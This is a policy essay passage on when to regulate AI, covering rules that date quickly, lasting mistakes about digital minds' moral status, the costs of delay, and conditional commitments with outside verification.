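An early rule can be out of date almost as soon as it takes effect. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that planned laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were based largely on the idea that larger pretraining runs would produce more capable AI. By then, companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models spend longer reasoning about a question.

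Caputo was right that a law about one technique can miss progress made with another, as the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows. But pretraining did not stall for long. Larsen and colleagues describe a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining results over the year to late 2026, so a government that stopped watching pretraining in 2025 would also have made a mistake. Both cases are a good argument for rules that officials can revise quickly, and a weaker one for having no rules.

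Mistakes about moral status could last much longer. Slavery continued in Virginia for two centuries after the 1662 law on children's status. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove people's desire to reverse them.

They also called government regulation of digital minds premature because so little was known about the subject. They first drafted their proposals in 2020 and did not expect any noteworthy regulation until AI had advanced dramatically, perhaps to the point of almost human-like personal assistants. AI has since advanced that far, but understanding of whether it has experiences has not kept up, so their reason for caution still has some force.

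Delay can also harm people. Altman and Brockman say that AI is already helping researchers find treatments for disease, and patients could die if a rule held up an effective drug by a year. Abolition did not involve this trade-off, since most British consumers risked only higher sugar prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation they recommend would require little sacrifice even if the intelligence explosion never came. That is true of research and storing model weights, but not of a long halt to training.

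One way to reduce these drawbacks is to agree now on a restriction that applies only if a stated condition is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this for claims to resources in space, where limits could begin once an intelligence explosion was under way. A similar agreement could work for AI training, but only if outsiders could measure the condition and the companies could not decide for themselves whether they had met it.
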